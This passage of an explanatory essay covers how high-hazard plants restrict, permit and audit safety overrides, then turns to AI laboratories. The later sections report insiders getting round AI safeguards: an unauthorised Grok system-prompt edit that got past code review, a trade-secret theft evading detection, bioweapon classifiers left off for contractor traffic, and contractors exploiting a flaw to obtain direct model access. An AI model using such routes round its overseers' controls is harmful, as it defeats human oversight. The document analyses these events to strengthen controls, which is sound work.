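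Electronic monitoring avoids that problem because it continues after the auditor leaves. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units where badges recorded whether each person cleaned their hands. Compliance rose considerably, though less in units that had started with lower compliance, and the gains eventually faded.

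Some units later stopped monitoring individuals, and their compliance fell below where it had been before the monitoring began. Staff may have come to clean their hands because of the badge and seen less reason to do it once the monitoring stopped. They may also have concluded that managers no longer cared. Managers may instead have ended the monitoring because they had already lost interest, in which case compliance might have fallen anyway. Unless this explains the whole decline, a plant that monitors its key-holders for a year and then stops could end up with more unpermitted overrides than it had at the start.

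### Costs of vetting and monitoring

Staff who lose their duties when they are ill have a reason to hide illness. People in the Human Reliability Program must report any condition that needs treatment, and they can avoid having anything to report by not seeking treatment. There is little public evidence on how often they do this, but there is survey evidence on pilots, who also risk losing their work for medical reasons. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 3,765 American pilots, about 56 per cent of whom said they had avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificate. Pilots with this worry may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

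The programme tries to make it easier for staff to be honest. They can ask for an evaluation themselves, temporary removal does not automatically affect their pay, and people who complete treatment for drug or alcohol problems can return, subject to three years of unannounced tests. These protections encourage honesty only if staff trust them, and someone who knows that any doubt will count against her may still keep quiet.

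Monitoring may also make people feel less responsible for their own conduct. In an experiment reported in *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues (2022) told some workers that they were under electronic surveillance and gave every worker a chance to cheat. The workers under surveillance cheated more, though the effect was smaller when people thought the monitoring was fair. Both this result and the seemingly contradictory hospital trial could be right, because the hospital staff had just learned that the software could catch a particular act, while general surveillance can annoy people without convincing them that it will catch anything.

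Gardner and colleagues recommend positive incentives as well as controls. They report less insider misbehaviour where staff feel their organisation supports them. Support may improve conduct, but organisations may also give more support to staff who behave well.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Reactor applicants must consent to the background check and can correct errors in it, and the Human Reliability Program allows only a few medical staff to see psychological records. But an applicant who refuses consent cannot have the job. Credit checks can also count against people whose debts come from illness or low pay. The best defence is that the intrusion should match the possible harm, so an employer should ask more of someone who can reach weapons material than of someone who can see customers' addresses.

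Behavioural observation also relies on people who may not want to report a colleague. They may worry that a friend will lose her job, fear retaliation, or assume that someone else has already spoken up. In Teixeira's unit, colleagues feared an overreaction. Employers can make reporting easier by using reports to get people help and by explaining what happens after a report.

### How little is known about whether vetting works

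There appears to be no published controlled comparison showing whether the Human Reliability Program or reactor access authorisation reduces sabotage, theft or ordinary violations. Everyone in the relevant jobs has to take part, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the government keeps many of the records confidential.

Serious insider incidents are too rare for their numbers to show whether vetting works. If a group of sites had two every ten years without vetting and one with it, researchers would need about 230 years of records under each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence for vetting, because guards, locks and the two-person rule protect these sites too.

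The number of failed drug tests or revoked certificates shows that a programme is active, but not that the people it removed would have caused harm. The number of people it clears also doesn't show that they will stay reliable. Of the more than 200 convicted American spies, all but one seem not to have intended to spy when they entered government work. Some said they had treated the five years between security reinvestigations as an opportunity to misbehave. This is a good reason to check people more than once, though it does not prove that a yearly review would have caught them.

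Ordinary violations are common enough to count, so it would be easier to test whether the reviews predict those. Several reactor operators could compare supervisors' yearly reviews and staff exam scores with later departures from procedure in plant records, without letting the supervisors see those records first. This would show whether a supervisor's judgement predicts compliance better than a written test. Both would probably look less useful than they are, because people who fail either one lose access (range restriction).

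## How overrides are restricted, recorded and audited in high-hazard facilities

People who pass every background check can still break rules, so high-hazard facilities also use controls that don't depend on one person's willingness to comply. They limit what each insider can reach, require two people for some actions, set conditions for bypassing a safeguard, and have someone else review the records. Regulators and standards bodies describe these controls in detail, but there is much less evidence on how well they work, and most of it comes from individual cases.

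### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving each person only the access that the job requires. The technician would hold the key only to her own vessel and return it to a locked cabinet after her shift. The IAEA recommends dividing access to a nuclear site by area, duty, time and information, so that one insider is unlikely to have everything needed for a malicious act. For example, a worker might be able to enter a vault only during his own shifts and not know when the material inside is due to be moved.

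Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Gardner and colleagues suggest that one person should write a change to software, another review it and a third test it. They also want one person to make backups and another to restore them, because an administrator who controls both could destroy records and make sure no good copy survives.

One of their cases shows what can happen without this division. An organisation's executive director had access to both its bank accounts and its accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself, recorded regular suppliers as the payees, and altered bank statements to match invoices he had invented. A court ordered him to repay $400,000. He obviously knew that stealing was against the rules. If a colleague had received the statements directly from the bank, the director would have had to deceive or recruit that colleague.

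These controls depend on the employer knowing what access each job needs and keeping the list up to date. When people change jobs, employers often give them new access without removing the old, which Gardner and colleagues call privilege creep. A clerk who moves from approving suppliers to paying them may then be able to do both. Gardner and colleagues recommend checking permissions at every change of job and at least once a year.

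They also warn that staff can easily get round a separation of duties that exists only as a written policy. The need-to-know rule on Teixeira's network had the same weakness. Small organisations can lack the staff to separate duties, since a night crew of three cannot fill five roles. Somebody must always be able to change the permissions, so the IAEA wants sites to protect the machines that make badges and the systems that grant access.

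Separation of duties can also fail because people collude. At an American motor vehicle department, a clerk and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over more than five years. One insider took the money in the car park and another processed the application inside. They charged $800 to $1,600 per licence, which comes to at least $800,000. The clerk was fined $200,000 and sentenced to more than three years in prison.

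### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule in an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) says that two-person rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man version.

Under the two-person rule for work with nuclear material, the IAEA says both people should have a clear view of the material and of each other. Both should also be trained to recognise an unauthorised act or an incorrect procedure, and be able to report it in time to prevent a theft. A person who is present but does not understand the work does not satisfy the rule, so two names on an attendance sheet are not enough to establish compliance.

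Suppose each of two people would go along with an improper act 5 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, both will do so 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so a two-person rule makes the act 20 times rarer.

But colleagues rarely decide independently. Suppose the second person simply defers to the first half the time. Deference alone then lets the act through 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent of the time. She will also sometimes agree after thinking about it, which raises the total to about 2.6 per cent, and the second person has made the act only about half as common. More generally, if the first person would go along with a share p of improper acts, and the second defers a share d of the time and otherwise agrees with a share q, then

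Share of improper acts that go ahead = p × (d + (1 − d) × q)

With p and q both at 5 per cent, the results are:

| How often the second person defers | Improper acts that go ahead |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.25% |
| 10% of the time | 0.7% |
| 20% of the time | 1.2% |
| 50% of the time | 2.6% |
| Always | 5% |

Failing to recognise an improper act has the same effect as deferring. If the second person is always willing to object but misses one improper act in five, the result is 1.2 per cent. Pressure that affects both people, such as a batch running two hours late, also makes them less independent.

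The IAEA warns that pairs become complacent through long friendship, and advises managers to rotate them whenever possible. Rotation should make partners less likely to defer to each other, but it does less to prevent deliberate collusion and may even make it easier. Suppose 2 people in a group of 40 would steal together. If pairs are chosen at random and then fixed, the chance that these two are paired is 1 in 39. If managers instead draw new pairs at random for each of 220 shifts a year, the two will work together five or six times a year on average. Rotation would still hamper a theft that takes weeks of joint work, but it might make a theft that takes a single shift more likely. Managers can reduce that risk by not announcing pairs in advance and not letting staff swap.

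In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists many classified files. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. In 2018, however, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person controls for its data centres and equipment rooms. Since Alexander's announcement, AI laboratories have used similar rules to protect model weights.

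A computer can check for two sets of credentials but not whether two people are using them. According to an NSA memo to Congress, a colleague typed his password at Snowden's computer, at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it. (Snowden has denied stealing passwords.) If the memo is right, Snowden could have given both approvals in a system that required one from each man. An administrator with enough access could also turn off the two-person requirement, so changing it should take two people.

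### Interlocks and permits to bypass them

An interlock makes a dangerous action physically difficult instead of just forbidding it. In one common design, the key that opens a machine's guard stays locked in the power switch until someone turns the power off. A worker therefore has to stop the machine before she can open the guard, whether or not she knows the rule. But staff sometimes have to test or repair the machine with the power on, so most plants also need an authorised way to bypass the interlock.

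Chemical plants and refineries usually follow the international standard IEC 61511, which covers automatic systems that shut a process down or make it safe when something goes wrong. HSE's *Guidance for retrospective application* recognises the British version as relevant good practice for assessing whether companies comply with the law. The technician's guard would normally come under machinery standards instead, but the same bypass procedure would suit it.

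Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, defines a bypass as temporarily disabling a device for testing, maintenance or start-up, or to keep operation safe and reliable. Extracts from the standard, published by Schneider Electric, a maker of safety systems, allow a plant to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last.

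The technician would write down why she needs to run the vessel with the guard open. An approver would check the reason, set an expiry time, and decide how to protect people in the meantime, perhaps with a barrier around the vessel and a colleague at the emergency stop. When the work ends, she would close the guard, and someone else would test that opening it stops the blades. Instrumentation Tools also recommends a management system to make sure staff remove each bypass once it is no longer needed.

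The time limit matters because less than four days of bypass a year can roughly double the chance that an interlock will not work when needed. Suppose an interlock fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If staff also bypass it for 88 hours a year with nothing in its place, it is out of action for another 1 per cent of the time.

Permits fail when they don't show crews all the work that affects a piece of equipment. On the day of the Piper Alpha disaster, workers had removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework and fitted a temporary cover. The public inquiry found that the night crew did not know the valve was missing. They knew of a separate permit for maintenance on the pump itself, but nothing linked it to the permit for the valve. The pump maintenance had not begun, so they thought they could put the pump back into service. Gas condensate leaked from where the valve had been and exploded.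 A single register of everything out of service, arranged by equipment, would reduce this risk, provided that crews read it at each handover.

The last step, restoring the safeguard, can also fail. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. Investigators found that the people who fitted and operated the switch did not fully understand it, so they left the padlock off and the switch could not work. They had broken no rule that they knew of. Testing the switch after they had put everything back would have revealed the fault, which simply checking that the tank had a switch would have missed.

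A permit system also works only if someone with authority is available. On the night of the technician's false alarm, the supervisor is at the far end of the plant. If approval takes forty minutes, the technician has a reason to turn the key first and do the paperwork afterwards. A plant could name a second approver on each shift or allow approval by phone with a photograph of the barrier. Both are less thorough than a visit, but they are better than a signature at the end of the shift, when the bypass is already over.

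### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets a user override a restriction at once when waiting even a minute would be dangerous. The user must give a reason, and someone is supposed to review the override afterwards. For example, a hospital computer might normally let doctors open only their own patients' records. When an unconscious patient who is new to the doctor arrives, the doctor clicks past a warning, types "emergency admission" and reads about the patient's allergies.

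US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access to electronic records and to review records of system activity regularly, but do not specify what share of emergency accesses hospitals must check. US reactor rules are stricter. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions only if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would be enough. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must report it to the regulator, normally within an hour if it involves the plant's technical limits.

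Break-glass access works only if people use it rarely enough for someone to review it properly. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined logs from a Norwegian hospital records system and found that staff used the exception so often and so widely that it was no longer really an exception. Many chose a ready-made or uninformative reason for using it. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the log was too large, and its reasons too vague, to audit for misuse.

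Most of those staff probably used the exception to do their jobs, not to snoop, because the normal permissions did not fit the way hospitals work. But such frequent use also makes snooping harder to detect, because one improper access looks like thousands of proper ones. There is little evidence on how many break-glass uses hospitals review, though the trial in which warning emails nearly eliminated repeat snooping suggests that following up is worthwhile.

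The IAEA warns that an insider might report a fictitious incident to distract colleagues, or create a real one to disguise a theft. A reviewer should therefore check independently that the emergency happened, perhaps by comparing the reason a doctor gave for an override with the admissions list.

### Logs that the person logged cannot alter

Reviewing overrides does little good if the people who make them can edit the record. The IAEA says sites should guard against changes to records of who opened sensitive information and when. The simplest method is to copy each entry immediately to a separate machine run by other people. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes this method and another that requires two people to approve the deletion of audit records.

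Software can also make changes to the log detectable by calculating a short number, or fingerprint, from each entry and the fingerprint before it. A toy version could start from 0, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the length of the new override in minutes, and keep the last two digits. Overrides of 12, 45 and 8 minutes would then have fingerprints of 12, 29 and 11. If someone later changed the 45 to 5, the last two fingerprints should be 89 and 31, which don't match the stored ones. Real systems use functions that make it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

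An administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, so the latest fingerprint has to go somewhere she cannot reach, such as another department's server. Numbering the entries and sending a signal every minute also helps, because a gap in either shows that someone may have stopped the log.

These measures do not ensure that the entries are true or complete, or that they identify the person responsible. In 2014 an insider at the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium drained the turbine's lubricant, which shut the plant for months. The culprit had still not been identified when the Nautilus Institute published *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*. Access records can show who was in the building, but dozens of people may have had a good reason to be there.

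Physical seals have similar limits. A plant might put a numbered seal on a bypass switch so that a broken seal shows the switch was used. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of seal they tried without being detected by the usual inspections. They took about five minutes per seal on average, using materials from any hardware shop. A seal will still reveal a bypass that someone doesn't try to hide, as is the case with most ordinary shortcuts.

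### How much an audit catches

Few employers can investigate every override, so they check a sample. If auditors choose 5 per cent at random, someone who makes one improper override has a 95 per cent chance that nobody will look at it. If she makes ten, the chance that auditors select at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 per cent. Selecting an override does not mean recognising that it was improper. If auditors recognise only half of the improper overrides they examine, the chance of catching her falls to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one of the ten, they would have to audit about 26 per cent of all overrides.

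Auditing 5 per cent of overrides may not deter her either. With the earlier figures of a £40 gain and a £600 penalty, she takes the shortcut unless the chance of being caught is above about 6.7 per cent. If auditors miss half the shortcuts they examine, the plant would have to audit more than 13 per cent of overrides to deter her.

Auditing suspicious overrides more often can improve detection without adding audits. Suppose a plant has 1,000 overrides a month, and 100 of them have no permit number or happen when no repair was scheduled. If eight of one employee's ten improper overrides are among those 100, auditors could check 40 per cent of the suspicious overrides and a random 1 per cent of the rest. That takes 49 audits, compared with 50 for a 5 per cent random sample of all overrides, and raises the chance of selecting at least one of the employee's improper overrides from 40 to about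 98 per cent. The plant should keep the random checks of the rest, because an insider who learns what looks suspicious will try to avoid it.

### Sagan's case against adding more checks

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns against automatically adding more people, as a manager might do in response to all these weaknesses. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan gave three reasons to think that more guards could make the sites less secure.

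Common-mode error is a failure in one part that disables the whole system. A second engine helps an aircraft fly if the first stops, but it can also catch fire. Each new guard is also another person who might help an attacker. After threats against Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, officials deployed extra security staff at her home to stop outside attackers. Two of her guards, one of them a recent addition, killed her that October.

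Social shirking occurs when people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. Overcompensation occurs when people feel safer because of extra protection and take more risks. Both can apply to approvals as well as guards. In the two-person example, deference half the time let 2.6 per cent of improper acts through. With a third approver, the figure falls to about 1.4 per cent if the second and third each defer half the time. But if having three signatures makes them relax, so that each defers three-quarters of the time, the figure is 2.9 per cent, which is higher than with two approvers.

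In reply, Bunn accepts that extra people can reduce each other's performance but questions how large the effect is. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards would have zero effectiveness. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. The table shows the chance of stopping an attack under each assumption, if one effective guard is enough and guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

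| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

Bunn also points out that a larger guard force can cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards who face three attackers is a disaster, but one among twenty should matter much less. A larger force also has enough people to apply the two-person rule. Guards who expect to lose may run away, so reinforcements could make each guard more effective.

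No public data show which curve is right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation. Common-mode error made the system less secure as it grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. The simulated organisation hired more guards without increasing its capacity to control them, so part of the result follows from that assumption. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economics paper, shows mathematically that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable, but again only under some conditions.

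Bunn suggests testing this with mock attacks on guard forces of different sizes, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than they would on a normal shift. Until someone runs such tests, the safest conclusion is that each extra checker should have a separate task. Having a third person test the temporary barrier provides a check that a third signature on the same form does not. It also makes shirking easier to see, because nobody else will have done the test.

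### When the safeguard gets in the way

In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, who studies how people use designed things, recommended Sagan's paper and added a fourth reason. Capable, well-motivated staff find ways round security measures that stop them from doing their jobs, even when they have had training. The barcode workarounds on hospital wards fit this description.

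A safeguard that often gives false alarms has a similar effect. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons plant and reached the wall of a building that held enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. Bunn and Sagan report that the protesters set off several alarms. But a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was construction work. More training on the importance of alarms would have done little to fix the false alarms or the cameras.

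A record of overrides can show where the problem lies. Suppose a crew runs 400 batches a month on each of four vessels and overrides the interlocks 4, 5, 6 and 65 times. If fitters find that a faulty sensor caused 58 of those 65 overrides, the plant should replace the sensor. Suppose instead that each vessel has about 20 overrides, and that one technician made 60 of the 80 while working as many shifts as everyone else. The manager then has reason to find out what she is doing differently, though she may just have the most difficult shift.

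If staff keep opening a guard for the same good reason, the plant can give them a safer way to do the task. Many machines have a slow mode for cleaning or adjustment, in which the parts move only while the operator holds down a button at a safe distance from them. A technician could then see what she needs to without disabling the interlock.

Hospital prescribing software offers some evidence that redesigning warnings reduces overrides. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One displayed every warning the same way, and the other sorted them by severity. Doctors accepted 10 per cent of moderately serious warnings at the first hospital and 29 per cent at the second. For the most serious warnings, the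 figures were 34 and 100 per cent, but doctors at the second hospital could not override those warnings, so the 100 per cent is not evidence of what they knew or wanted.

Recorded overrides may fall only because staff have found a bypass that the system does not record. A plant can check for this by comparing the override log with independent records. For example, production records may show that a batch finished sooner than it could have with the guard shut.

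### What approvers and auditors need to know

These controls make safety depend less on the technician's knowledge of the rules and more on that of approvers and auditors. An approver has to recognise that a request is improper, and an auditor has to recognise it from the paperwork. At Tokaimura, the qualified man who approved the shortcut missed the danger. The extracts from IEC 61511 also require operators to be trained to use bypass switches correctly, so under the standard a permit does not replace understanding.

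The usual multiple-choice test is a poor check of whether an approver can tell proper permit requests from improper ones. A manager could give each approver 20 realistic requests, 10 of which should fail. One might have an expired time limit. Another might look complete but list, as its temporary protection, an emergency stop that maintenance has disconnected. The manager should count proper requests refused as well as improper ones approved, because an approver who refuses all 20 will catch every bad request, but on a real shift her crew would soon stop asking for permits.

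Approvers must also be willing to refuse, and Kerviel's checkers generally were not. If the supervisor who signs the technician's permit also has to explain why the batch is late, he has much the same reason as she does to take the shortcut. An engineer from outside production would have less to gain from approving the permit.

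## What AI laboratories do about staff who can bypass controls

AI laboratories also use approvers, mostly to control access to their models and code. Public evidence on how well this works comes mainly from the companies themselves, and from two incidents at one company and a theft at another. None of it measures what staff know about the rules.

### What staff can override

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Engineers who train a model or keep it running need access to the systems that hold the weights, so some of these engineers could copy or alter the weights.

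Other staff control the systems around the model. A chatbot usually works from a system prompt, written instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. An employee who can edit the prompt can, within minutes, change the answers that millions of people get. Filters called classifiers check questions and answers and block dangerous ones, but staff can switch the filters off for a test or exempt a trusted customer. Staff also build test environments, closed systems for finding out what a model can do, and whoever configures one decides whether the model inside can reach the internet.

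The executives who decide whether to release a model have the most powerful override. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board, which has to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway.

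These safeguards mostly protect people outside the company, and training tends to have weaker effects on rules of that kind.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

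Babuschkin attributes the change to a gap in what a newcomer had learned, which teaching would naturally address. But his explanation also means that one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone. A compulsory second approval is meant to catch changes by people such as newcomers who have not absorbed the culture.

In the second incident, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt, and Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised and a breach of its internal policies in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." Someone who bypasses a review process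 usually knows that it exists, so if xAI's account is right, this was probably a violation and not an error.

That account warrants caution because xAI investigated itself, did not name the employee and did not explain how the person got past the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI also did not say what happened to the staff involved. Musk had posted about a supposed genocide of white South Africans, and some commentators doubted that a lone employee was responsible. No published evidence establishes who made the change or why. Around the same time, Grok produced responses questioning the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause.

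The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Outsiders can partly check the first remedy, publishing the prompts, and The Decoder confirms that prompts appeared on GitHub. Publication is a useful control because it does not depend on anyone inside the company, and users had caught the February change by reading the prompt. However, a published copy does not prove that the same text is running. No outsider appears to have published a check of the other two remedies. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a code update that had brought in outdated instructions, but did not call the update unauthorised. Either the reviewers missed the problem or the update did not go through the new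 review, which would mean the promised checks had a gap.

Neither incident shows how often xAI's staff follow the rules on prompts. The public noticed both because Grok's answers or instructions looked odd. A change that made the answers slightly worse on an obscure subject might have gone unnoticed.

### The theft of trade secrets at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train AI, but no model weights. Prosecutors said he avoided immediate detection by pasting the contents of internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

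Like Teixeira, Ding had signed agreements that set out the rules. According to prosecutors, he also signed a statement in late 2023 that he had kept none of the company's confidential information. His signature was weak evidence of compliance. The badge trick shows that checking computer records against door records works only if both are accurate.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The judge later set aside the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Business Today (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised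 release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

American law allows up to ten years in prison for each count of trade-secret theft, but staff who followed the case may now expect a lighter penalty than they would from their training slides alone. If people comply because they fear punishment, that would weaken the effect of knowing the rule, unless staff also concluded that violations had become more likely to be detected.

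### RAND's five security levels

Companies describe their security in their own terms, which makes it hard to compare. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a laboratory could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attackers whose attempts it should usually stop |
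|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state intelligence services in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same services when the theft is a top priority |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3, so a laboratory that claims only SL2 is not claiming to stop a dishonest employee. RAND's recommendations include keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights and running an insider-threat programme.

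The scale covers the theft of weights. It barely addresses someone who edits a system prompt or approves an unsafe release, so even an SL5 laboratory could have an incident like xAI's. No leading laboratory appears to have published an outside certification of its level.

### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

Anthropic has published more than most AI laboratories about its controls on staff. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label, distinct from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls.

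Anthropic requires two-party authorisation for access to its model weights. An employee who needs access proves her identity with a physical security key and writes down her reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. This resembles a good permit for bypassing an interlock, and the automatic expiry removes the risk that somebody forgets to end the bypass. Anthropic does not report how many requests approvers receive or refuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether approvers check the requests or simply defer to the employee.

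Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because a large model's weights take up a lot of space. In a hypothetical example, an insider sending out 2 terabytes of weights at 100 megabytes a second would finish in about five and a half hours, perhaps during one night shift. At 1 megabyte a second it would take 23 days, which would give a monitoring team time to notice. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.

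This limit works whether or not the insider knows the rules, but it protects only large files. If Ding had taken 5,000 pages at 100 kilobytes each, copying them out at the slower speed would have taken a little over eight minutes. The limit also doesn't stop an insider from adding a harmful line to a system prompt, because that doesn't require moving any data out of the company.

Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing the code that handles model weights and security. It requires extra reviews of some changes, gives named teams responsibility for the most important parts, and makes programmers sign each change cryptographically, so the record shows whose key approved it. These measures are aimed at the kind of failure xAI reported. In the same document, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so staff could still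 get round some of the controls, with or without permission.

### Which insiders the policy covered

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders, a term Anthropic defined by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no access to those systems.

The excluded group is almost the same as the group of staff who can bypass controls. Two-party authorisation still applied to them, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls as a whole would stop them. This falls short of a full defence against the insiders covered by SL3 on RAND's scale.

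The exclusion was also new. Anthropic's change log shows that until 14 May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision came in the same month that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, which makes it look as if the company adjusted the standard to match what it could deliver. Anthropic described it as a minor revision to a footnote. Critics have pointed out that the excluded group may also include employees of the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights, whom Anthropic does not hire or train.

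Admitting the limit has some merit. Stopping a person whose job is to work with the model weights is much harder than stopping a colleague from another department, and a company that promised to do it might not be able to keep that promise. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it would keep improving its measures against more sophisticated insiders.

### The policy since February 2026

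Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version in force from 8 July 2026 covers insiders at length, but most of the strongest language about them is in the recommendations for the whole industry.

The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, among other things. Its plan calls this "eyes on everything". In principle, it covers people with any level of access. But such behaviour is rare, so the searches have the usual problem of a low base rate, and someone else will need to watch the people who run the logging system.

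Under the stricter recommendation for the industry, a developer whose AI can do the work of its researchers should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require limits on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and security at roughly RAND's Security Level 4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone.

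thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February version, says that security must now protect against insider threats, and approves. The July text supports a weaker reading. For models that could help an amateur make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and ASL-3 left out the insiders with the most access.

### What Anthropic has reported about its own failures

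In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of model tests three days late and replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests did not use standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin the policy mentioned. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk.

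The staff who carried out these rules probably knew them as well as almost anyone, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation, although Anthropic said two of the rules were ambiguous. The late tests look more like what the pharmacy study calls an optimising violation, because Anthropic says the delay let staff produce better results. Anthropic also concluded that it needed a better way to track its own compliance.

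It has since promised to let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, to a choice of recipients, and to give the board a summary every quarter. A policy update posted in March 2026 also lets staff inquire informally about possible breaches, which could help with errors because someone who is unsure of a rule can ask without accusing anyone. About once a year, an outside firm is to review whether the company followed its main procedures, but not the results of those procedures. The policy does not commit the company to publishing the review.

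Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the one of 14 August 2026 disclosed a much larger gap than those of 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models, about 400,000 a day. The contractors did not have to override the classifiers, because nobody had switched them on for those exchanges. Testing the contractors' knowledge of the rules could not have revealed this, but asking a model one test question on a forbidden subject might have. The Next Web also reports that contractors at one supplier exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them direct access to a model, which does sound like an override.

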